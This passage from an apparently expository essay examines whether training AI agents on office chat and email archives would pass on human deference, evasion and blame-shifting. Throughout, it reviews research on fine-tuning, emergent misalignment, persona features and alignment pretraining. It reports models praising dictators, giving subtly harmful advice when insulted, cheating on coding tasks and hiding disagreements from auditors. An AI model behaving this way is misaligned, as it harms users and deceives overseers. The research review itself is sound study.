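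The Enron part of this study is small, and the combination of the sender's and recipient's ranks explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in deference. The emails date from March 2001 to February 2002, a period that includes Enron's bankruptcy, so staff who feared for their jobs may have been unusually careful with rivals. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that office messages teach a simple rule of deferring to whoever is senior.

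All of these researchers measured wording, but the deference that matters for an AI agent is giving up a view because of who holds the opposite one. A person can write "I may be wrong, but this will fail" without changing their mind, while another replies "Fine" and drops a sound objection. None of the Enron studies tries to count how often people deferred in this sense, which would require knowing what each person believed before the exchange and what the pair then decided.

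### Bad news and the route upward

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, people learned that a stranger had good or bad news waiting from home, and they were more likely to tell him which it was when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the test to exclude other explanations, including an existing relationship between the two people and an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. People can therefore be reluctant to give bad news even when the listener has no power over them.

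People seem reluctant to give bad news in writing too. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people in which the recipient of the news got in touch face to face, by text message or by email. Messengers were more reluctant when the news was bad, and the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good. Office mail used to train a model could therefore contain evasions that the writers meant kindly.

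People have further reasons to stay quiet at work. The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become normal across a whole company when its managers fear criticism and believe that they know best. In 2003, with Patricia Hewlin, they published interviews with 40 employees, 85 per cent of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. A single occasion was enough to be counted, and the figure doesn't show how often people did speak up. Bregolin cites two later findings about middle managers. Those at Nokia were less likely to give their superiors negative information while the company was struggling in the market, and those in another study were less willing to send information upward when they had a longer chain of superiors above them.

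In *Moral Mazes* (1988), based on interviews and observation at large American companies, the sociologist Robert Jackall described how managers avoid reporting bad news directly. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on email writing, summarises his account. A manager who finds a serious problem can't just report it, because the report may make his boss look negligent for having missed it. Instead, he lets the information spread informally among colleagues. By the time someone has to make a decision, the people who need to know about the problem do, and nobody is on record as having brought the bad news.

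If Jackall is right, searching an archive for messages to superiors will miss much of the escalation. A manager might ask a colleague in another department, "Have you seen the Q3 numbers?" The colleague mentions them at lunch to someone who plays golf with the director. The director hears about the numbers, but the log contains only a harmless question between equals. Jackall's managers worked in the 1980s, before office chat, and their habits may not carry over to a software startup with a dozen staff. But the incentive he described exists wherever a boss can lose face over a subordinate's discovery.

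### Blame, and sentences with nobody in them

In experiments published in 2010, Nathanael Fast and Larissa Tiedens, who also worked on the Enron deference study, found that blame can spread from one person to another. In one experiment, some participants read that Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, had blamed special interest groups for a failed special election, while others read that he had taken responsibility. Those who read that he had blamed the groups were more likely to blame other people or circumstances when they described an unrelated failure of their own. The effect disappeared when participants first had a chance to affirm values that mattered to them, which suggests that reading about the governor blaming others had made them want to protect their own self-image.

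This result concerns human readers, who have a self-image to protect, so we can't assume it holds for a language model. It does suggest that blame-shifting may cluster in office archives. If one manager's excuse prompts others, some teams or periods will contain many excuses and others few, and a firm-wide average would describe neither. Official records may also miss blame that people express privately. Mitra and Gilbert, in *Have You Heard?*, found gossip at every level of Enron's hierarchy, mostly between peers, and Gilbert told Georgia Tech that the share was almost 15 per cent. Not all gossip is hostile, so this figure isn't a count of accusations.

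Software companies encourage the opposite habit with blameless reviews, or postmortems, which the engineers involved write after a serious outage. The engineers record what happened minute by minute, what each person knew at the time, which weaknesses in the system contributed, and what the company will change. They assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, so that nobody has a reason to hide a mistake. John Allspaw popularised the practice in a 2012 essay about his work at the online marketplace Etsy, drawing on safety research in fields such as aviation and medicine. Google described its own version in a 2016 book on running large computer services.

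A blameless review of the invented outage might record that the on-call engineer applied an untested settings change at 07:55, that orders began to fail at 08:00, and that the release tool accepts changes without a test. It would recommend fixing the tool. The company's files could contain both this review and the same engineer's message blaming the hosting provider. Companies usually write such reviews only for larger incidents, and calling a review blameless doesn't stop its readers from blaming someone in chat. Still, the reviews are a large body of workplace writing in which people explain their own errors in detail.

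Candid and evasive accounts can look alike. *White-Collar Chaos*, a 2026 conference paper based on a close reading of 81,365 Enron emails, found that messages connected with criminal activity tended to have a professional, passive tone and to leave out who had acted. Ordinary formal English has some of the same features. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines it partly by hedges and passive constructions, giving the example "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." Blameless reviews also leave out names, as a matter of principle.

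A sentence such as "An untested change was applied at 07:55" could therefore come from an honest review, a stiff memo or an attempt to shield a culprit. The surrounding text shows which. An honest review gives the cause and the mechanism even if it names no one, whereas the message about the hosting provider gives a false cause. A researcher who measured blame-shifting by counting passive verbs would put all three in the same category.

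### What a log leaves out

People often take the most delicate part of a conversation to the phone or a meeting room, and the Enron threads may show signs of this. Prabhakaran and Rambow were surprised to find that superiors' requests went unanswered more often than subordinates' requests. Enron's staff more likely phoned back, walked over or just did the job than ignored their bosses. If so, the archive records the order but not whether the employee obeyed or argued.

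Hidden faults that staff never write about make the escalation rate in a chat log too high, and reports made by phone make it too low. Suppose staff report 60 of 100 faults to a manager and hide the other 40. If 20 of the hidden faults never appear in writing, the log shows 80 faults and 60 escalations, a rate of 75 per cent instead of the true 60 per cent. If staff also make 30 of the 60 reports by phone, after discussing those faults in chat, the log still shows 80 faults but only 30 escalations, or 38 per cent. Without knowing how staff used the phone, a reader can't tell from the log whether the firm hid its problems.

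People send other messages mainly to create a record. The recipient learns nothing from "Per our call, you're happy to go ahead without the test", since he was on the call, but the sender gets proof that someone else made the decision, in case the launch goes wrong. The message could pass for good record-keeping, but whether it is honest documentation or an attempt to shift blame in advance depends on what the two people said on the call.

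### How selection skews the evidence

Enron's mail became public because of an investigation, but the company helped determine which messages were released. Officials told Fragale and colleagues that the public database held the messages Enron had supplied. The researchers could not find out what the company had withheld and guessed that it was the most incriminating mail. Losing that mail would seriously weaken a study of blame, but it mattered little for theirs, because everyday messages are a good place to study everyday deference.

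The released mailboxes also overrepresent their owners. In Bregolin's data, 132 mailbox owners sent 68.65 per cent of the emails. A message between two employees whose mailboxes were not released would normally be missing, so the archive contains few messages between ordinary staff. The collections now on sale have less of this problem when they cover every account in a company, as the Spirit Airlines archive appears to.

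Message archives sold by companies have a different bias, because most of the sellers have failed. According to Bregolin's paper, after Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, suddenly resigned in August 2001, superiors who emailed subordinates became much more likely to give them information than to ask for it, and the information became more precise. A failing firm's last months might therefore contain franker explanations from managers, while the Nokia interviews suggest less frankness from subordinates. Two companies studied by different methods can't establish a general pattern, but they make it unsafe to treat a failed firm's final year as a sample of normal office life.

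The Spirit sale also excludes safety and disciplinary records. Staff may have argued in Teams about who damaged an aircraft door, and a formal inquiry may later have cleared the person they accused. The corpus would then include the accusation without the inquiry's finding. It would also lose evidence that blaming someone falsely, or hiding a fault, had consequences.

The exclusion may also remove some of the most candid writing. US airlines commonly run voluntary reporting programmes in which crew and mechanics describe their own mistakes in return for protection from most punishment. These reports are aviation's closest equivalent to the blameless review. The excluded safety records probably contain them, in which case the package will lose many of its open admissions of operational error. The IT tickets remain, so the formal accounts of failure that are left may mostly concern computers.

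### Consistent and conflicting habits

The habits tied to rank look the most consistent. Subordinates report, hedge and pass on what others have said, while superiors ask and direct. Several teams found parts of this pattern with different methods, but they all used turn-of-the-century email from Enron, an American energy company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Prabhakaran and colleagues call for a repeat with other organisations. Fragale and colleagues' result on peers complicates the pattern, and it is the one result with some support from outside Enron.

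Messages conflict far more in how they handle blame and escalation. The same engineer may admit fault to a teammate, mislead a client and write a careful review, suiting each message to its reader and purpose. Style also varies with the writer's job. *Stylistic variation in email* (2021) identified four styles in a subset of Enron's email, including technical support and decision-making, and linked them partly to the writer's position in the company. An archive of support tickets could therefore contain quite different descriptions of faults from an archive of executives' email.

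A buyer who combines the archives of many firms would probably change the balance between these habits. If subordinates hedge to their bosses in most companies, each new archive adds more examples of hedging. But rules about blame vary between firms, and even between channels, so the combined data would contain many incompatible examples.

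## Does training on how people react change a model's character?

A model trained on a lot of hedging might learn only to write "I might be wrong, but" more often, or it might develop a disposition to avoid commitment, even in tasks where nobody writes that way. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence that training text can produce dispositions, although none used office messages alone.

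### Telling a wording from a disposition

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the replies of junior engineers who doubt their own judgement, and the model then opens its emails with "I might be wrong, but". The model may have learned to doubt itself, or it may have learned only the phrase. A better test is to use a task where the phrase is useless, such as a multiple-choice question that the model can answer, with "I don't know" added as an option. The model should choose that option more often than it did before fine-tuning if it has learned to doubt itself, and about as often if it has learned only the phrase.

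The test needs comparisons, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model a little. The developer should train another copy on bland replies in the same format. They should also check that the first copy still knows the answers, since a model that had lost knowledge would say "I don't know" more often too. The change should last even when the prompt no longer casts the model as an engineer.

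Asking a model to describe itself is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and then tested how they behaved. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a questionnaire trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that psychologists expect in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had little effect on its sycophancy. So if a model trained on office mail calls itself cooperative, we learn very little about whether it would give in to a manager.

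### Six beliefs and a late bus

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with most of these comparisons in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's reactions, memories and explanations. They used three pairs of beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They use "belief" to mean a pattern in a model's responses and make no claim about experience.

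The training data were short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. For each belief, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 343 replies to questions like "What went through your mind?" The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs. A filter rejected replies that named the belief. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. The loss covered only the replies, as in the SFT formula above.

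For the test, clinicians wrote 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Nine clinicians who didn't know the key matched 79.5 per cent of the replies to the intended belief, against 16.7 per cent by chance. The models wrote nothing in this test. Each reply r to a context c received the score

`score(r | c) = (1/|r|) Σ_t log p(r_t | c, r_<t)`

where |r| is the number of tokens in the reply. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice. Dividing by length keeps short replies from winning just because they contain fewer tokens.

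Training covered only immediate thoughts, and the main analysis used five other kinds of question: what the person believes about themselves, what rules they live by, how they cope, what they notice or remember, and why an event happened. On these, models chose the reply that matched the trained belief between 31 and 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent before training (a rise of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points), though they still chose a different reply most of the time.

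On questions about why an event happened, which are the closest to blame, the increase was 9.7 to 23.6 points, depending on the model. A model trained to react as an incapable person would more often attribute a failure to its own inability. This self-blame is the opposite of the engineer's story about the hosting provider, but it shows that training on reactions can change how a model explains events, even when the training never asks for an explanation.

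### How well the result holds up

Fine-tuning on neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce the shift. Shared wording explained little of it, since none of the 576 test replies appeared in the training data and the third of test items least similar to the training text still shifted by 15 points. A general change in tone didn't fully explain it either. Of the choices that matched the trained belief's positive or negative tone, 46 to 52 per cent were that belief, compared with the 33 per cent expected if only tone mattered. Models trained on "unlovable" were an exception, moving further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable".

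Training on even the neutral replies made models choose the "worthy" reply 14 to 24 points more often. In a separate test with messages from users in distress, models trained on these replies suggested seeking help less often than the untrained models did, by 33 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training a model to talk like a person. Office chat is also human conversation, so fine-tuning on it might weaken some of an assistant's useful habits even if every message were candid and fair.

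A check by Wu and colleagues weakens the case for a disposition. They measured how much training had raised each reply's score after the empty prompt "Say something." and subtracted that rise from the result. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Most of the change was therefore a general preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the situation. That preference could come from a stable belief about oneself or from a habit of producing such sentences.

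### What the models did

The behavioural tests are better evidence. Wu and colleagues took 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and added "I don't know" as an option. They compared models trained on "incapable" with models trained on "capable", using only questions that both answered correctly without the extra option.

| Model | "I don't know", trained on "incapable" | "I don't know", trained on "capable" | Ratio |
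|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three training runs | 9.8–12.9% | 3.1–4.4% | 2.7–3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The two versions of each model did about equally well without the extra option, so the training hadn't removed the knowledge. The models also hadn't simply picked up the phrase, since it occurs in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and in 5 of the "worthless" replies, which had a smaller effect on this test. However, the ratios compare two opposite kinds of training, so some of the gap may come from the "capable" models becoming overconfident.

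This looks like a disposition that an employer would notice. An agent that knows why an order page failed but says it doesn't know is less useful, and may send people looking for a cause it could have given them.

The results on deference are much weaker, and they don't show that training on self-doubt makes a model submissive in general. Models trained on "worthless" were 7 to 15 points less likely than those trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. But the training didn't make models conform more to a user's wrong answer. When a user pushed back, the "incapable" versions of Llama changed their answers 11 to 47 points more often than the "capable" ones, while Qwen and Gemma showed almost no difference. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted a bad deal in a negotiation more readily than those with negative beliefs.

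Part of the shift on the clinicians' test also remained when the models' role changed. In training, the models were told that they were ordinary people talking with a counsellor. Between 44 and 88 per cent of the shift remained when they were given a standard assistant prompt or no such prompt.

Office messages differ from this training data in nearly every way. Another model wrote the replies in the data, and each reply expressed one belief and was about feelings. An engineer who writes "this may be the cache" is usually talking about the cache, not feelings, and the hedge may only be polite. Nobody has tested whether a model trained on polite hedges from competent people becomes less willing to answer.

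### Whose words, and how many voices

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways. The table shows the resulting shift, in percentage points, on the five kinds of question left out of training.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
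| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Training on the model's own replies had the largest effect, but the effect of training on the worksheet was still more than half as large. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam somewhat more than their judgements about themselves, while models trained on their own replies showed the reverse. The format matters as well as the person, since the first-person thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts.

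Fine-tuning on one employee's replies, as Modal did with its chief executive's Slack messages, resembles the first row. Next-token training on a whole thread is closer to the second row, because the file names the speakers. If the pattern carries over, labelling messages as other people's words would weaken but not remove their effect on the model. It may not carry over, because Sam was always the same person with the same belief and never argued with anyone.

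Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of replies in which between 20 and 80 per cent expressed one negative belief and the rest were either neutral or expressed the other two negative beliefs. They measured how much further the model shifted towards the first belief than towards the other two on average. Adding replies that expressed the other beliefs reduced this difference by 6.2 points more than adding the same number of neutral replies.

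Some of that reduction comes from how it was measured, since replies expressing the other beliefs should pull the model towards those beliefs. The model may have become just as negative overall, but less distinctly "worthless" or "incapable". This suggests that in a corpus with many authors, differences between people partly cancel out, while anything they share can remain. People seem to hedge to superiors fairly consistently, so a model would be more likely to keep that habit than any one team's way of assigning blame.

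Wu and colleagues gave the model no way to predict which belief would come next, but in a company's chat archive, job titles, channels and recipients show when people hedge and when they are blunt. A model could learn to hedge or be blunt depending on these cues, and an average over the archive would not show this.

Training a model on behaviour that suits its original setting can make the model behave badly in other settings. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models only on examples that were appropriate in their own context, then testing them where the same behaviour was wrong. The rate of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent on gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent on privacy. An employee who keeps an internal disagreement from a client may be acting properly. An agent that learned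 from her might also keep it from an auditor, and someone reviewing the training messages individually would find nothing wrong.

### Enron's email in a personality test

One experiment included real office email. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on different parts of The Pile, an open training set. They made 11 variants, using about 68.6 million tokens for each. According to the appendix, the "Business Advisor" variant was trained on Enron's email, the technical question site StackExchange and the discussion site HackerNews.

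Wang and colleagues then gave the variants a questionnaire of about 1,000 items on five personality traits, with scores from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Llama-3-8B before | "Business Advisor" | Range of all 11 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.84 | 2.77–3.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.93–3.46 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 3.10 | 2.91–3.16 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 3.08 | 2.86–3.14 |
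| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.99 | 2.75–3.15 |

Agreeableness, the trait closest to deference, hardly moved, but this isn't good evidence that Enron's mail is harmless. The variants may have been answering almost at random. Their scores are all near 3, with standard deviations from 1.07 to 1.58, and random answers would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41. None of the variants was instruction-tuned after this training, and Han and colleagues found that models at that stage give less stable answers to personality questions.

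Wang and colleagues don't give Enron's share of the mix either. If they sampled the three sources in proportion to their size in The Pile, Enron made up only about 2 per cent. They also didn't train a version on the other two sources alone, so the effect of the email can't be isolated.

The abstract goes further and claims a causal link between the language of the training text and personality. One proposed mechanism is that text full of commands makes a model more extraverted. Across the 11 variants, however, the correlation between the share of commands and extraversion in the published figures is about −0.3, the opposite direction from the one proposed. With so few variants, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to be significant at the usual level. The variant trained on mathematics had by far the most commands in its training text and scored 2.99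 for extraversion, below the original model.

Their account of agreeableness has a similar problem. The "Business Advisor" and the "Technical Communicator" learned from text with almost the same balance of personal and impersonal pronouns, yet scored 3.08 and 2.88. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the stronger swings of sentiment in technical forums. They may be right, but with five language measures, five traits and 11 variants, it is easy to explain any score afterwards. To test the idea, they would have to change one feature of a text, such as its commands, and keep the rest the same.

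### Training on real posts

Another experiment used real messages, though from social media. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues continued the pretraining of four models on Twitter/X posts and then repeated their instruction tuning. They compared a set of short, very popular posts with a control set of long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the archives now on sale.

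The personality test consisted of questions about how the model would act in described situations. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score, out of 100, rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the short, popular posts. It rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts and to 29.4 after training on an even mixture of the two. All three training sets therefore raised the score substantially, but the share of "junk" posts doesn't neatly predict the size of the increase. Without the control set, Xing and colleagues might have attributed the whole change to the popular posts.

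Post length had a clearer effect on safety. In a comparison that ignored popularity, the model's risk score on a set of harmful requests was 89.8 after training on short posts and 61.2 after training on long ones, compared with 61.4 for the original model. Slack messages are also short, so it is worth testing whether office chat has the same effect. It may not, because short posts on Twitter/X probably differ from long ones in subject and tone as well.

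Later training only partly repaired the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000. The 50,000 examples contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts, but the model still did 17.3 points worse than the original on a reasoning test and 17.4 points worse on the harmful requests. A commercial developer would use far more post-training, but the experiment shows that a small amount of human chat can have effects that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't quickly remove.

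### Does an early influence survive later training?

Researchers now study how long such influences last as a separate subject, usually called alignment pretraining. They mostly use documents about AI systems, on the theory that a model learns from them how an AI is likely to behave and later behaves that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They filtered most of that text out of one model's data. They added invented stories and articles, about 1 per cent of the total, to the data for two others, showing AIs behaving well in one case and badly in the other. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios that offered a good and a bad action, on topics such as deception and sycophancy.

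| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios related to the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Only the good examples changed behaviour in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. We would expect this if the model had learned particular stories from the bad examples but no general tendency.

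All the models then went through the same SFT and preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted. Training on a purchased archive would probably also happen late, in continued pretraining.

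In March 2026, a team at OpenAI reported a follow-up in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. Then they applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on documents about good AIs still did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, but the gaps were smaller.

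In most chat tests, the two models scored about the same. When the models worked as agents, including on impossible coding tasks that test whether they cheat, neither model's average score differed significantly from that of a model not trained on the documents. The model trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that other documents, or earlier training on them, might work better. Still, the training's influence showed up in questions close to the training text and faded in realistic work, which looks more like a learned association than a disposition.

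Later training seems to matter too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents linking AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training for helpfulness weakened this kind of value, while training on code left it intact, again in a single 8-billion-parameter model.

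If that pattern holds for office habits, whether they survive would depend on what post-training covers. Developers already train assistants to be helpful and polite, which would directly counter a curt or evasive tone picked up from Slack. Fewer training examples may cover when to tell a manager about a fault, so a habit of keeping quiet might persist. This is a guess based on results about animals and code.

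These documents describe what an AI does, often with its reasons, whereas office messages mostly show what people do. Recent archives may contain some talk about AI tools, or messages that AI agents wrote, but Enron's email contains neither. The results of Tice and colleagues therefore don't show that a model would treat an engineer's cover-up as an example for its own behavior.

Researchers also haven't settled whether early influences last through long reinforcement learning, which is the training for which companies most often say they want office data. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) review conflicting studies in *It's Just a Small Weapon* and call the answer unclear. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the work of Tice and colleagues, has since made this question the centre of its research.

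## Which of the many speakers would the assistant come to resemble?

The speakers in an office archive behave differently from one another, so a model has no single set of habits to take on. The invented outage thread has an engineer, a manager and a client, and a real archive also has help-desk staff, directors and automated bots. Researchers have a fairly developed account of how an assistant gets its character from the many people in its training text. If that account is right, some of these speakers would influence the assistant much more than others.

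### Many characters and one assistant

In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models can serve as models of agents. People write for reasons, so a program that predicts their text well has to infer something about their beliefs and aims. The training text as a whole doesn't express consistent beliefs, because the people who wrote it disagree. But a model can infer from the opening of a single document what sort of person is writing, and continue as that person would. A model trained on an office archive would learn to predict what both an engineer and her manager would write, and to tell from context which of them was writing.

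Murray Shanahan and two co-authors described chatbots as role players in *Nature* in 2023. In their account, a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one at the start of a conversation. Their example is the game of twenty questions. Unlike a person, who picks an object and sticks to it, a model that says it has thought of an object hasn't picked one. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies.

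Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, developed these ideas into an account of assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. All three work at Anthropic, and they claim no originality for the basic idea. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and later training serves as evidence about which of them the assistant is. According to the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, training on a prompt x and a reply y gives more weight to characters who would answer x with y, and less to the rest. In symbols, for a character c:

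`P(c | training) ∝ P(c) × Π_i P(y_i | x_i, c)`

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the product runs over the training examples. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can bring out different versions of the assistant.

Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the assistant being candid and 10 per cent to it being a character who covers for its boss. A developer fine-tunes the model on the engineer's message blaming the hosting provider, placed in the assistant's turn. If the candid character would write such a message 5 per cent of the time and the other character 60 per cent, one example raises the probability of the other character from 10 to 57 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't justify treating fine-tuning strictly as this kind of updating.

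When a model is trained to predict every token in the thread, the engineer's message is labeled as hers. The message is then evidence about engineers, so on a plain reading of the account, it should have little effect on the assistant.

### Evidence from insecure code

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The models gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the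 same code as material for a security course.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking who would write each reply. Someone who secretly adds a security hole to a customer's program is probably malicious, subversive or joking, while a teacher who writes the same code for a class is none of these. Training on the secretly insecure code makes the assistant more like the person who would write it.

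Researchers at OpenAI then looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Several features linked to misaligned personas became more active in the misaligned models, and one, labelled "toxic persona", affected the behaviour most. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have brought out a kind of character that the model had already learned.

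*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this work on four open-weight models. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, while those fine-tuned on good advice on the same subjects almost never did. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

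Nadaf had one 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded the differences as directions in its internal activity. When he blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions he had found to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment doesn't separate learning that advice from becoming misaligned more broadly.

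The effect is also less regular than the early reports suggested. In Nadaf's runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and the security-course version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, which reverses the original order. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure it at once. Tests of office chat will therefore have to control for length.

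A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* made the more basic objection that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so a model trained on such code should have stayed decent. A defender replied that the examples in the experiment look deliberate. The commenter was not persuaded and wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

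The objection has more force for office text. A hedged email could come from someone tactful, unsure or frightened, and we can't tell from the account which of these the assistant would become. Ordinary failings at least don't seem to make a model malicious. Wu and colleagues put some of Betley's questions to their models trained on beliefs such as being incapable. These gave misaligned answers at most 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for models trained in ways known to cause emergent misalignment.

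### The assistant's neighbours

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the assistant's position among other characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 answers in each role. They then averaged each model's internal activity over the answers to get a vector for each role. In all three models, the role vectors varied most along a line from fantastical or solitary characters, such as bards and hermits, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end.

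The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

`axis = mean activity as the default assistant − mean activity in the other roles`

Pushing a model's activity along this axis changes how it behaves. Alibaba's Qwen, told to act as a debugger and asked its name, normally answers that it is Qwen. When Lu and colleagues pushed it away from the assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they applied the axis to models that had only been pretrained, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant thus appears to be built largely from human characters the model learned about in pretraining.

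In conversation, a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. Coding and writing help kept it near its default, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own nature moved it away. Routine office work would probably keep an agent near that default, though a conversation with a distressed colleague might not. Lu and colleagues didn't test frontier models or any model in a reasoning mode, and their list of roles is probably incomplete.

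The list of roles reported as closest to the assistant includes evaluator, reviewer, consultant, analyst and generalist, which mostly involve giving advice or judging other people's work. None of the roles on the list is a junior employee. In Meta's Llama, the procrastinator was among the roles least like the assistant.

### Traits borrowed from people in stories

*The Assistant Axis* shows which characters resemble the assistant, but not whether the assistant picks up their habits. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments that are closer to training on chat logs. The researchers fine-tuned models to write short stories on request, with only human characters, and then tested the models in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

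In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories about someone asking for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser was helpful until insulted and then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model gave such advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a simulated user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. When GPT-4.1 was trained only on harmless stories, it did so in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

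Another experiment used stories in which characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language showed that they disliked the work. After these stories, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after neutral stories. The characters never stated the preference, so the model can't have copied a sentence that expressed it. An office archive contains no descriptions of body language, but delays and curt replies might reveal similar attitudes.

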